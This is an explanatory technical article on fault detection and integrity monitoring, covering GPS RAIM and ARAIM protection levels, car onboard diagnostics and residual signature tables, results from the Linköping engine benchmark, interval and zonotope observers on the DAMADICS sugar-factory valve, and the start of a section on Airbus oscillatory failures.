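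The false-alarm probability is sensitive to the size of ordinary errors. If their true standard deviation is 20 percent larger than assumed, the probability rises from 0.00001 to exp(-23.0/2.88), or 0.00034. Copple's error budget is conservative. Even without errors from the satellites themselves, it allows a standard deviation of 2.44 m for a satellite overhead and 7.48 m for one 5 degrees above the horizon, while the measured horizontal errors were mostly below 2 m.

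A larger standard deviation doesn't guarantee that extreme errors follow a normal distribution. *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) describes alternatives that give inconsistent measurements less weight. These improve the position estimate when large errors are common, but the false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities that certification requires are hard to calculate for them.

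Errors can also persist or affect several satellites together. *New Advanced RAIM Improved Availability* describes biases from antennas and distorted signals that repeatedly affect users in the same way, even when no satellite is faulty. The usual form of RAIM tests each set of measurements separately and, as GPS World's *Improving ARAIM* notes, treats successive sets as uncorrelated. Unlike some leak detectors, it therefore doesn't accumulate evidence over time.

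Two simultaneous faults can mislead the receiver more seriously. Suppose that in the six-satellite example the measured distances to the two neighbors of a healthy satellite are each 50 m too long. The residuals are exactly those that would appear if only the distance to the healthy satellite were wrong, and 81 m too short. The receiver therefore excludes the healthy satellite. The position error rises from 15 m to 56 m, but the residual falls to zero because the other five measurements agree perfectly. As with the frozen vanes on the Airbus flights, they agree because of shared errors.

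Two independent faults rarely occur at once, but some causes affect every satellite in a system. Berz's list of threats includes wrong data about the Earth's orientation, which the ground stations use to prepare the broadcast orbits. If this error rotates all the orbits by one arcsecond around the Earth's axis, a receiver at the equator calculates a position 31 m too far east or west. All the distances still fit that position, so RAIM can't detect the error.

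A spoofer, who broadcasts counterfeit signals, can produce the same result deliberately by making all the distances consistent with a false position. According to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*, many regions report jamming and spoofing daily. On 16 September 2026, the agency used encrypted signals from Europe's Galileo satellites to calculate positions during an interference exercise in Norway. Encryption helps because it lets a receiver check a signal's source, which a consistency check can't do.

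### Advanced RAIM

Receivers can now use Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou as well as GPS. Berz warns that adding them to the old RAIM would be incorrect. The *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report* explains that the original method used fixed assumptions about the errors and fault rates of GPS, while newer systems may have higher fault rates that decline as they mature. Advanced RAIM, or ARAIM, lets ground organizations supply and update these numbers. For each satellite, they give the size of its ordinary errors, a bound on its bias and the probability P_sat that it is faulty. They also give a probability P_const that a whole system is faulty. Receivers will use two frequencies, which lets them measure most of the delay from the upper atmosphere.

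ARAIM's standard algorithm compares positions instead of only adding up residuals. It calculates one position from all satellites and others that each leave out a possible fault j, which may be one satellite or a whole system. If the two positions differ by more than a threshold T_j, the receiver raises an alarm. When there is no alarm and fault j is present, the error of the full position is at most T_j plus the error of the position without the faulty satellites, whose standard deviation is σ_j. The vertical protection level V therefore comes from

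Σ_j P_j Q((V - T_j)/σ_j) = permitted risk

where P_j is the probability of fault j and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Blanch and colleagues recommend keeping a chi-square test as well.

V depends heavily on the assumed fault rates. Suppose a single fault has T_j = 20 m and σ_j = 3 m, and the permitted risk is 1 in 10 million. If the fault's probability P_j is 0.00001, Q has to be 0.01 and V is 27 m. If the engineer doesn't assume the fault is rare and sets P_j to one, V is 35.6 m. The ARAIM TSG, the technical subgroup that wrote the reference algorithm, gives a vertical limit of 35 m for the approaches ARAIM is meant to support, so a receiver that sets P_j to one could not be used for them.

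The available data can check the assumed rate of individual satellite faults better than the rate of faults that affect the whole constellation. Berz shows a simulation with P_sat = 0.00001 for individual faults and P_const = 0.0001 for constellation faults. At those rates, 30 GPS satellites would produce about 41 satellite-hours of individual faults in the 15.5 years of the FAA's data, enough for a rough check. Constellation faults would total only about 14 hours for GPS over the same period, and 3 hours in the FAA's three and a half years of Galileo data, so the estimate could depend on a few events or none. Alonso Alonso (2022), in *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, estimated both probabilities for Galileo from data recorded between 2017 and 2022.

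ARAIM is now an international standard, but the equipment is not ready. ICAO announced in April 2025 that its council had adopted the rules, which became applicable on 27 November 2025, according to ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025). Berz expects the first service, for horizontal guidance, to start around 2026. It can start with default fault rates based on the satellite operators' commitments. However, RTCA, the American body that writes receiver standards, schedules the standard that includes horizontal ARAIM for June 2027 in its *Terms of Reference* (2026). Vertical guidance, which Berz expects around 2030, is only under consideration for a later revision.

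## Car and truck engines: finding which equation failed

Regulators also decide what a car's diagnostics must find. California's Air Resources Board (CARB) requires new cars and light trucks sold in the state to have an onboard diagnostic system. This software monitors the emission controls. When one fails, it turns on a warning light and stores a fault code. CARB's *Malfunction and Diagnostic System Requirements* applies from the 2004 model year, and an earlier rule covered 1994 models. The International Council on Clean Transportation, or ICCT (2021), calls California's program the most comprehensive in the world and the basis of the European one. These laws created a mass market for fault diagnosis, although CARB's 2015 *Proposed Regulation Order* states that their purpose is to reduce emissions.

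Many of the required checks need little or no model. The American federal rule, which J. J. Keller reproduces, defines a component's malfunction as a failed check of circuit continuity, rationality or functionality. A continuity check detects a broken wire, and a functionality check tests whether the component responds to a command. A rationality check tests whether a reading makes sense given the other signals, so it is a simple form of analytical redundancy. Each vehicle has 75 to 200 such diagnostics, according to slides from CARB. The catalyst monitor relies more heavily on a model, because no sensor measures tailpipe emissions directly. The manufacturer works out how emissions vary with the catalyst's performance, and the software then estimates that performance from oxygen sensor readings.

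Monitors run only in suitable driving conditions, and one that rarely runs can miss a fault for months without ever giving a wrong result. California therefore sets a minimum frequency, which for heavy-duty engines from 2013 onward is at least one trip in ten, according to TransportPolicy.net's *US: On Board Diagnostics*. The earlier California rule, in the version on Justia, let manufacturers leave the warning light off for catalyst and misfire faults in the 1994 and 1995 model years. They could also ask to do the same for other monitors that used new or very sophisticated methods. They still had to store the fault codes, which presumably let them find false alarms before their customers did.

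### Reading a fault from the pattern of alarms

A warning light only requires detection, but a mechanic needs to know which part to replace. Take two flows, a and b, and three sensors:

y1 = a, y2 = b, y3 = a + b

The only check is y3 - y1 - y2 = 0. An error in any sensor violates it, so an alarm doesn't show which one is wrong. A fourth sensor that measures the difference, y4 = a - b, makes four checks possible, each of which leaves out one sensor. In the table, 1 means the residual reacts to the fault and 0 means it doesn't.

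| Residual | y1 fails | y2 fails | y3 fails | y4 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 = y3 - y1 - y2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r2 = y4 - y1 + y2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r3 = y3 + y4 - 2y1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r4 = y3 - y4 - 2y2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are structured residuals, each built to ignore certain faults, and each column is the signature of one fault. If r1, r2 and r3 raise alarms and r4 does not, the pattern matches the first column, which means y1 has failed. The F100's filters also left out one sensor at a time, but that method compared how well the filters fitted instead of matching a pattern of alarms.

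Only two of the four residuals are independent, since r3 = r1 + r2 and r4 = r1 - r2. The other two add no information about the sensors, but they make it possible to identify the fault from the alarms alone. The table assumes a single fault. If y1 reads one unit too high and y2 one unit too low, all four residuals have the same values as if y4 alone read two units too low.

### Structural analysis

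An engine model has dozens of equations, and engineers may have to choose the sensors before they know the parameter values. Structural analysis needs only a list of which variables appear in which equations. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) points out that it is useful early in the design because it doesn't need parameter values.

The list forms a bipartite graph, with a point for every equation on one side, a point for every unknown on the other, and a line from each equation to every unknown it contains. An algorithm then pairs as many unknowns as possible, each with a different equation that could be used to calculate it. In the example, it can pair a with the first equation and b with the second, which leaves the third and fourth equations available as checks.

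The Dulmage-Mendelsohn decomposition uses such a pairing to divide the model into three parts. The under-determined part has more unknowns than equations, the just-determined part has equal numbers of each, and the over-determined part has more equations than unknowns. *On the Selection of Calculable Residual Generators for UAV Fault Diagnosis* (2017) explains that faults are detectable only in the over-determined part, because only that part has equations left over. If a fifth sensor measures a + c and no other equation contains c, the sensor's equation belongs to the just-determined part. The engineer needs the sensor's reading to calculate c, so no equation is left to check the reading.

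The same decomposition also shows whether one fault can be isolated from another. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) gives the usual definition: a fault is isolable from a second fault if its equation stays in the over-determined part after the second fault's equation is deleted. It is then possible to find a residual that responds to the first fault but not the second. With three sensors, deleting one equation leaves two equations for two unknowns, so isolation is impossible, but a fourth sensor leaves three equations and makes it possible.

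To build the residuals, the engineer looks for minimal sets of equations. Each has one more equation than unknowns and contains no smaller set with more equations than unknowns. Jung (2020), in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, notes that these sets suit isolation because each covers as little of the system as possible. In the four-sensor example, any three equations form a minimal set. Two of them determine a and b, and the third gives the residual.

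Because the method ignores coefficients, it can be too optimistic. If the fourth sensor measured 2a + 2b, the graph would be the same, but the sensor would only repeat y3 and nothing could separate a fault in y1 from one in y2. If it measured 2a + 2.1b, the residual without y2 would be

y4 - 2.1y3 + 0.1y1

An error in y1 is now multiplied by only 0.1 in this residual. If all the sensors are equally noisy, y1 has to be wrong by 23 times the standard deviation of its noise to shift the residual by one standard deviation, but the table would still show a 1.

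### Giving the model its own column

A column can represent any equation, including an assumption about the dynamics. Suppose the heated vessel has two thermometers, and its heat balance is x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k), as before. There are three residuals:

| Residual | Thermometer 1 fails | Thermometer 2 fails | Heat balance fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1(k) - y2(k) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y1(k+1) - 0.9y1(k) - u(k) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
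| y2(k+1) - 0.9y2(k) - u(k) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the thermometers agree but both heat-balance residuals raise alarms, the pattern suggests that the model is wrong. This is dynamics invalidation with isolation, which was not possible with a single thermometer whose error could follow any time course.

Damaged insulation, a dead heater and a draft all produce the pattern in the third column, so the pattern can't show which of them upset the heat balance. To separate the heater from the rest, the engineer can split the equation into one for the heater delivering the commanded heat and one for the vessel keeping nine tenths of its excess temperature. A meter reading of the delivered heat can then be used to check the first equation and to replace u in the second. If the reading matches the command but the heat balance still fails, either there is a draft or the coefficient 0.9, on which the safety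 proof depends, is wrong.

The engineer can also conclude that the model is wrong only if the two thermometers don't share a fault. If both read five degrees low, they still agree, and each heat-balance residual settles at -0.5. This pattern matches the third column, so the engineer would reject a correct model.

If only thermometer 1 reads five degrees low, the first residual is -5 and the second is -0.5. The table marks both residuals with a 1 for this fault, but with a threshold of 1, only the first would raise an alarm. That pattern matches no column and is equally close to the two thermometers' columns.

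### Missing alarms and surplus residuals

In a real engine, some columns contain others. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) gives a signature table for a turbocharged petrol engine with 11 possible faults. With the original seven residuals, one fault raised no alarm and three pairs of faults had identical columns. Adding six residuals made that fault detectable and separated two of the pairs. Both faults in the remaining pair set off all 13 residuals, so the table can't separate them.

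In the same table, a fault in the air flow sensor triggers four residuals, while a fault in the air flow itself triggers only two of those four. If a sensor error is too small to trigger the other two, the pattern is the same as for an air flow fault, and a mechanic may look for a leak that isn't there.

A more cautious method uses alarms but ignores their absence. In the four-sensor example, suppose y1 develops a small error. With equal noise in all sensors, r3 is the residual most likely to react, and its alarm makes y1, y3 and y4 possible causes. An alarm from r1 then rules out y4, and one from r2 rules out y3. The faulty sensor stays on the list unless there is a false alarm. The disadvantage is that some faults can never be identified with certainty. When only the two air flow residuals react, the sensor also remains a possible cause, however long the other two residuals go without reacting.

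Adding sensors increases the number of candidate residuals, so the engineer also has to choose among them. If ten sensors each measured a different combination of a and b, any three would form a minimal set, giving 120 residuals, only eight of them independent. Computing all of them would be wasteful, but using very few makes the diagnosis sensitive to a missing alarm. In the four-sensor example, r1, r2 and r3 are enough to give every fault its own column. But a failure of y1 sets off all three, and if one of these alarms is missing, the pattern matches a different sensor. With r4 included, a single missing alarm leaves a pattern that matches no column, so the engineer at least knows that something is missing.

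### The Linköping engine

*The LiU-ICE Benchmark* (Jung, Frisk and Krysander, 2024) describes a four-cylinder turbocharged petrol engine on a test bench, which engineers at Linköping University in Sweden have made available for testing these methods. The model covers the path of the air through the filter, compressor, intercooler, throttle and cylinders, then out through the turbine. It has 94 equations and 90 unknowns, and structural analysis shows that all four of the benchmark's faults can be detected and told apart. Participants receive the equations without the coefficients.

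The measurements are those of an ordinary production car. Eight sensors measure three pressures, two temperatures, the air flow, the engine speed and the throttle position. The commands for the fuel and the wastegate, a valve that lets exhaust gas bypass the turbine, are also known. Each recording lasts about half an hour and follows a standard driving cycle with city and highway sections. After two minutes, the engineers either opened a leak 4 or 6 mm wide in the intake manifold or scaled the signal of one sensor by between -20 and +15 percent. The scaled signal came from the air flow sensor or from the pressure sensor at the intercooler or the intake manifold. The engine's control unit reacted to the false signal, so a sensor fault could also change the true pressures and flows.

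Six teams took part in the first competition, in 2024. They had eight recordings for training, which contained only low readings for the faulty manifold pressure sensor and only high readings for the faulty air flow sensor. Jung, Frisk and colleagues (2025), in *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data*, then tested the methods on other fault sizes:

| Method | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Correct fault ranked first, when detected |
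|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network residuals with classifiers | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| Four small regression models, continuously re-estimated | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| Matching the distribution of raw signals | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| Neuro-fuzzy models with alarm counting | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| Deep network using correlations between signals | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| Variational autoencoders | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

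Anna Sztyber-Betley of Warsaw University of Technology, who submitted the first method in the table, first tried structural analysis. She computed all the minimal sets, fitted models to fault-free data and used the theoretical signatures, but this failed. Several minimal sets used the same measurements but had different signatures, so it was unclear which signature a fitted model should have. A residual derived from known equations is insensitive to a fault because of how it combines the measurements, but a network trained on healthy data can learn any combination that holds while the engine is healthy. With a second structural method, every partial model reacted to every fault. Sztyber-Betley linked these problems to the engine's feedback loops and interconnections.

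The team from the University of Bergamo isolated faults best. They chose the inputs of their four regression models largely from the physics of the engine and used some of the models' changing coefficients as residuals. At 20 samples per second, one model had a memory of about 50 seconds and the others of almost three minutes. To decide whether a residual had reacted, the team used the method from *Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis Analysis and Open-Set Classification of Time-Series Data* (Lundgren and Jung, 2020), which compares the distribution of recent values with distributions from the training data. They then looked up the pattern of reactions in a signature table that they had built from recordings instead of equations. The table had a third symbol for residuals whose reaction didn't matter, such as one that reacted to the leak only sometimes.

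Jung and colleagues think changes in outdoor air pressure and temperature between recordings probably caused the other methods' false alarms. They see Bergamo's use of re-estimated coefficients as a promising way to make residuals less sensitive to such changes. The competition had only six entries, which differed in almost every respect, so its results can't show which of Bergamo's choices mattered most.

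The methods also had trouble with fault sizes they hadn't been trained on. When the intercooler pressure sensor read 10 percent too high, as in the training data, the autoencoders identified the correct fault 99.8 percent of the time. At 15 percent, they detected the fault in every sample but never identified it correctly. A larger fault should be easier to isolate, so the autoencoders had apparently learned patterns specific to particular recordings rather than how the fault affects the engine.

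### Structure combined with learning

The 2025 competition provided more training data, and Pill, Jung and colleagues warned participants in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* that the secret test data might come from a different driving cycle. A team from Vanderbilt University won. In *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe using structural analysis to choose four minimal sets that should in theory isolate all the faults. The chosen sets have numbers as high as 519, so there were apparently at least that many candidates. For each chosen set, they trained a small neural network on healthy data to predict one measurement from others.

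Matching the alarms to the signature table worked only moderately well, because the data were noisy and limited. The team therefore trained another network to identify labeled faults from the four residuals. This network could use the sizes of the residuals, which a table of zeros and ones discards, but training it required recordings of every fault. On its training data, the network gave the correct fault an average probability of 73.8 percent. On the secret test, which used city driving and included no leak faults, the figure was 66.2 percent, compared with 77.6 percent for the same kinds of fault in the training data.

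Detection was much less reliable. The team used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce healthy data, and treated samples it reproduced badly as suspicious. The alarm came on when at least 80 percent of the samples in the last seven seconds were suspicious, and then it stayed on. This gave no false alarms on the competition's original recordings. In city driving, however, the alarm was on for 91.3 percent of the time in a healthy engine. Because the alarm can't switch off, it must have come on very early in the drive. The 100 percent detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the method can tell a faulty engine from a healthy one.

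This failure mattered less in the scoring than it would in a car. Pill and colleagues averaged the detection rate, the isolation accuracy and the share of healthy samples without an alarm. Coursey and colleagues won with 71.2 percent, and the runner-up scored 60.5 percent. If the winning system's alarm had always been on and its isolation accuracy had stayed the same, it would still have scored about 55 percent.

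The autoencoder had learned what healthy driving looked like on one route, but the engine was also healthy on another. Coursey and colleagues suggest updating the autoencoder continually during use or including more physical knowledge. But continual updating requires the system to identify which new data are healthy, and it could learn to treat a slowly growing fault as normal.

Work on the same engine continues. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) started with a large number of candidate residuals and selected the smallest group that gave the best detection and isolation. Linköping University lists a 2026 paper in which Jung and Westny use ensembles (groups of separately trained models) for faults that don't appear in the training data. The DX Competition's *DXC'26* announcement includes the engine among the 2026 benchmarks.

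## A sugar factory valve: alarms from guaranteed bounds

Most of the methods tested on the Linköping engine learned from recordings what healthy data look like, and several gave false alarms when conditions changed. In the set-membership approach, engineers instead decide in advance how large the model and sensor errors may be, calculate every reading a healthy machine could produce within those limits, and raise an alarm only when the actual reading is not among them. Engineers have tested this approach on DAMADICS, a benchmark built around a control valve at a sugar factory in Lublin, Poland.

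### The valve and its faults

DAMADICS was a research and training network that the European Commission funded from 2000 to 2003. One of the valves it studied controls the flow of thin juice in a sugar factory's evaporation station. A positioner compares the valve rod's position with the desired one and sends a command to a transducer, which lets compressed air into a chamber. The air pushes a diaphragm against a spring, and the diaphragm moves the rod. *Robust Fault Isolation Using Non-Linear Interval Observers* (Puig, Stancu and Quevedo, 2005) uses six measured signals: the rod position, the chamber pressure, the pressures before and after the valve, the flow and the positioner's command.

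Warsaw University of Technology's *Damadics Benchmark* defines 19 faults that researchers can insert in a simulation of the valve, including a clogged valve, a perforated diaphragm, a faulty pressure sensor and a drop in the air supply. It also provides the factory's records for 28 days in October and November 2001, which cover healthy operation, natural faults and faults that engineers introduced on purpose.

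### Every reading a healthy system could produce

Suppose the engineers know only that the heated vessel keeps between 85 and 95 percent of its excess temperature at each step, and that the thermometer is never off by more than 0.1 degrees. The heating is 0.5 and the thermometer reads 5. The true temperature is then between 4.9 and 5.1, and the next one lies between

0.85 × 4.9 + 0.5 = 4.665 and 0.95 × 5.1 + 0.5 = 5.345

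With the thermometer's error added, the next reading must lie between 4.565 and 5.445. Any other reading raises an alarm.

If damaged insulation lowers the coefficient to 0.8, a vessel at exactly 5 degrees cools to 4.5, and the alarm sounds unless the thermometer reads more than 0.065 degrees too high. After a reading of 0.5, however, the permitted range is 0.74 to 1.17. A damaged vessel at exactly 0.5 degrees warms to 0.9, and its reading will be between 0.8 and 1.0, which is within that range, so no alarm sounds.

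This check uses only the latest reading, and it can miss a fault that a longer history would reveal. With the heating still at 0.5, the damaged vessel eventually settles at 2.5 degrees. From a reading of 2.5, the permitted range is 2.44 to 3.07, so another reading of 2.5 passes, however often it repeats. The engineer can detect the damage by carrying the whole set of possible temperatures forward and keeping only those that also fit the new reading:

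- The first reading of 2.5 allows 2.4 to 2.6.
- One step later, the model allows 2.54 to 2.97 and the reading again allows 2.4 to 2.6, which leaves 2.54 to 2.6.
- After another step, the model allows 2.66 to 2.97, and none of these temperatures fits a reading of 2.5.

The engineer can also search for coefficients that fit the readings. A reading of 5 followed by one of 4.5 requires a coefficient between 0.765 and 0.837. This range doesn't overlap with 0.85 to 0.95, so the assumed model is wrong. If only the insulation has changed, the range also gives an estimate of the new coefficient. *Fault Diagnosis and Fault Tolerant Control Using Set-Membership Approaches* (Puig, 2010) describes both versions of the test.

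### What the alarm guarantees

If the bounds are true, the test never raises a false alarm, because the calculated range contains every healthy reading. A single reading outside the range proves that at least one assumption is wrong, so the engineer doesn't have to accumulate evidence as on the F-8. (Some sliding-mode detectors offer a similar guarantee.)

The test can miss a fault. Puig writes that "nothing can be stated" when the reading is inside the range. RAIM, by contrast, allows some false alarms but detects errors above a known size with a required probability.

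An engineer can also prove the vessel safe for every coefficient from 0.85 to 0.95. At the limit of 12 degrees, this allows heating of only 0.6 instead of the earlier 1.2. An alarm then means this proof may no longer apply, but it doesn't show whether the insulation, a draft or the thermometer is responsible. Without an alarm, the engineer knows only that the readings so far could have come from a vessel that meets the assumptions.

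### How much to trust the measurements

Puig compares three ways of calculating the permitted range. A simulator uses the model and the commands but not the readings. A predictor starts again from the latest reading at every step, as in the first calculation above. An interval observer lies between the two because it corrects its range only partly toward the reading, by an amount that depends on the observer gain.

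The table compares them for a healthy vessel that has settled at 5 degrees. The last two columns show how long the alarm lasts after the thermometer suddenly develops a constant bias. The detector still allows for an error of 0.1, but the readings in this example contain no noise.

| Method | Permitted readings | Bias of -1 | Bias of -2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (gain 0) | 3.23 to 10.1 | no alarm | permanent alarm |
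| Interval observer (gain 0.4) | 4.37 to 5.74 | 1 step | 4 steps |
| Predictor | 4.565 to 5.445 | 1 step | 1 step |

The simulator's range is wide because a vessel with a coefficient of 0.95 would settle at 10 degrees. The predictor's range is narrow, but it shifts with the faulty thermometer's readings. Once the thermometer reads 3, the predictor's range for the next step is 2.87 to 3.55, and the alarm stops.

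### Boxes that grow

With several state variables, the set of possible states is harder to describe. The simplest description is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each variable. But the true set is rarely a box after the first step, so the computer has to put a larger box around it. The next step starts from this larger box, so the added space carries over, a problem known as the wrapping effect.

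Suppose a system has two states, both starting between -1 and 1, and each step rotates the state vector by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a fifth. After one step, the true set is a smaller, tilted square, but the upright box around it is 13 percent wider than the original. If the calculation draws a new box around the previous one's image at every step, the limits after ten steps are ±3.4, while the true limits are ±0.11. The calculated range grows without limit even though the system is stable, so the test soon can't detect anything.

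Puig and colleagues avoided wrapping by recalculating the range from the initial state at every step. This calculation takes longer as the history grows, so they limited it to a sliding window of recent data.

A zonotope is a more accurate shape that is still easy to calculate with. It is the set

X = {p + Hz, with every z_i between -1 and 1}

where p is the center and each column of H is a line segment. A square has two such segments, and more segments give a shape with more sides. When the system moves forward one step, the computer multiplies p and H by A, and the result is exact. In the rotating example, the zonotope turns and shrinks with the true set, so after ten steps its limits are the correct ±0.11.

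Each new noise term adds a column to H. With two noise terms per second, H gains 7,200 columns in an hour. The computer therefore has to reduce the zonotope's order from time to time, for instance by keeping the longest segments and replacing the short ones with a box that contains them. The bounds are still guaranteed because the new set contains the old one, but the box reintroduces a little wrapping. *ZETA* (2025) presents a software library for estimation and fault diagnosis with zonotopes.

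The observer gain also affects the size of the set. Apart from errors in the model, the estimation error of a linear observer follows

e(k+1) = (A - LC)e(k) + w(k) - Lv(k)

where w is the disturbance and v the sensor noise. Choosing L involves the same compromise between speed and noise as in an ordinary observer. *Interval Estimation for Bounded Jacobian Nonlinear Systems by Zonotope Analysis* (2025) adds a term for nonlinear behavior to this equation. It uses an ordinary observer for the best estimate and a zonotope for the possible error around it. In his slides, Puig, in *Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control Using Set-Based Methods*, also includes a zonotopic version of the Kalman filter.

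A suitable gain can remove the wrapping effect from boxes. If A - LC has no negative elements, raising one state never lowers another at the next step. The upper and lower limits can then be computed separately, each from its own previous values, and the box stays as small as possible. Meseguer, Puig and Escobet, in *Robust Fault Detection Linear Interval Observers Avoiding the Wrapping Effect*, applied this to a model of the DAMADICS valve, in which one coefficient is about -0.55. They show that choosing the gain to cancel negative elements widens the permitted range, so a fault must initially be larger to set off an alarm. At least in their analysis, which leaves out noise, the smallest detectable fault is the same as with other gains once the residual has settled.

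*Time-Invariant Polytopic and Interval Observers for Uncertain Linear Systems via Non-Square Transformation* (2025) changes the coordinates as well as choosing a gain. It proves that the limits always enclose the true state and that the size of the set stays bounded when the disturbances are bounded.

### Where the bounds come from

The guarantee is only as good as the bounds, and engineers usually have to estimate these from data. In the method that Puig describes, they fit the model to recordings of a healthy system and then widen the parameter ranges until the predicted range covers every recorded reading. For the vessel, with a fitted coefficient of 0.9 and a noise allowance σ, the coefficient's range has to extend on each side by

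λ = max over k of (|y(k+1) - 0.9y(k) - u(k)| - σ) / |y(k)|

If σ is 0.1 and the most extreme case is a prediction error of 0.35 at a reading of 5, then λ is 0.05 and the range is 0.85 to 0.95. This one sample determines the bounds, however many others there are. If someone had opened a door during the recording and caused an error of 0.6 at the same reading, the range would be 0.8 to 1.0, and the detector would classify the damaged insulation as healthy.

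The bounds can also be too tight, because a recording can't show the largest error that will ever occur. Suppose the engineers set the bounds from N healthy samples and conditions stay the same. The next sample is as likely as any of the N to be the most extreme, so it exceeds the bounds with probability 1/(N + 1). After a day of recording at one sample per second, they should expect about one sample outside the bounds the next day. A safety margin reduces this number but makes faults harder to detect. If conditions change, false alarms can become frequent.

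Meseguer and colleagues used narrow bounds for the valve, keeping each of the four coefficients within 1.5 percent of its central value. They had linearized the model around a single operating point, so a valve that moves through its whole range would probably need wider bounds or a model that changes with the operating point, like the F100's.

Puig found that comparing the reading with the permitted range was usually not enough to deal with noise, especially for the predictor, and recommended adding another test, such as one on the energy of the residual. If the noise stayed within its assumed bounds, the range comparison alone would prevent false alarms on a healthy valve.

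### Results on the benchmark

Puig and colleagues derived four residuals from the valve's equations, two with interval observers and two from static formulas. According to their signature table, four of the 19 faults affect none of the residuals, four have a unique signature, and the other 11 share theirs with at least one other fault. For example, a clogged valve, a perforated diaphragm and a faulty pressure sensor all affect the same two residuals.

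In simulation, both of these residuals reacted to a perforated diaphragm, but one alarm lasted only 20 seconds. The other alarm alone is the signature of a drop in the air supply, so a diagnosis based only on the current alarms would have changed to that wrong fault when the short alarm ended.

Puig later tested the diaphragm fault with a linear model. The simulator detected the fault immediately and kept its alarm on. The interval observer's alarm stopped after 300 seconds, and the predictor's stopped sooner. The pattern was the same for a clogged valve.

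Previdi and Parisini (2006), in *Model-free actuator fault detection using a spectral estimation approach*, used the same benchmark to test a method that needs no equations for the valve. They measured how closely two signals, usually the rod position and the flow, follow a linear relation at each frequency. An alarm sounds when this measure leaves the range seen in healthy data. The table compares their detection times with the results for interval methods. For the spectral method, the detection time is the time until the alarm comes on and stays on.

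| Simulated fault | Interval methods | Spectral, strict threshold | Spectral, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clogged valve | at onset | 405 s | 72 s |
| Perforated diaphragm | at onset | 243 s | 135 s |
| Faulty pressure sensor | detected | 261 s | 18 s |
| Pressure change across the valve | at onset | 15 s | 9 s |
| The four faults that affect none of the four residuals | not detectable | 162 to 657 s | 36 to 81 s |

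Interval methods were faster because they can react to a single reading, whereas the spectral method needs enough data to detect a change. But the spectral method detected all 12 of the faults that Previdi and Parisini tried, including four that the interval observers could not detect even in theory. Those four faults don't affect the interval observers' residuals, so the guarantee against false alarms doesn't help detect them.

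With the strict threshold, the spectral method gave no false alarms. With the loose one, the alarm was on for 22 percent of the healthy period in 11 of the 12 tests. The healthy period was only 400 seconds long, and the identical rates suggest that these tests all used the same healthy data, so they are weak evidence about false alarms over months of operation. The faults were also large and sudden, which favors both methods. Previdi and Parisini allowed 900 seconds for each fault, so under the benchmark's rules an alarm that stops after 300 seconds would count as correct for only a third of that time.

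### Real equipment

Previdi and Parisini also tested their method on the factory's records. On 20 November 2001, engineers caused a sudden pressure change across the juice valve that lasted about ten minutes. With thresholds calculated from the previous two days, the method detected the change after 21 seconds. It had given no false alarms in the ten and a half hours since midnight. The alarm stayed on for 1,050 seconds after the fault ended, because each calculation used the last 1,024 samples.

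Engineers at Warsaw University of Technology combined several simpler methods to diagnose faults in the factory's evaporation station. *Current Diagnostics of the Evaporation Station*, by Syfert, Rzepiejewski and colleagues, describes a system that uses models of parts of the process, rules of thumb about its behavior and comparisons between duplicate sensors. To isolate faults, the system applies an expert's rules using fuzzy logic, which allows a rule to be partly true.

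Zonotopes can also help engineers decide what to do after a fault. Puig used them on a model of part of Barcelona's sewer network, where a computer controls gates and storage tanks to prevent overflows during storms. If a gate or pump fails, the method calculates all the states and commands that are still possible and checks whether any of them meets the controller's goals. If none does, the controller can't compensate for the failure.

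## Airbus control surfaces: small oscillations and imperfect actuator models

On a fly-by-wire airliner, an electronic component in an actuator's control loop can fail and produce a sine wave, which travels around the loop and makes the elevator, aileron or rudder swing back and forth. Engineers call this an oscillatory failure. It is rare, but the structure has to withstand the loads from any oscillation that the flight computers don't stop, so designers add material, which makes the aircraft heavier. Airliners already have monitors that meet the safety rules, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the European research project ADDSAFE. The project aimed to detect smaller faults so that the structure could be lighter.

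### From structural loads to a detection limit

The requirement for the monitor has two parts, an amplitude and a number of cycles. Both come from the way a structure responds to shaking. If the surface swings at a frequency at which the wing or tail naturally vibrates, the load builds up over several cycles. With a damping ratio of 5 percent, a typical textbook formula gives the load after n cycles as a fraction of its final value:

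1 - exp(-2π × 0.05n)

The load reaches 27 percent of its final value after one cycle, 61 percent after three and 96 percent after ten. Suppose the unreinforced structure can just carry the final load from an oscillation of 1 degree. Smaller oscillations can then continue indefinitely, but one of 1.6 degrees has to stop within three cycles, and one of 3.7 degrees within one. If the monitor can't detect oscillations below 1.5 degrees, the structure has to carry 50 percent more load from this failure.

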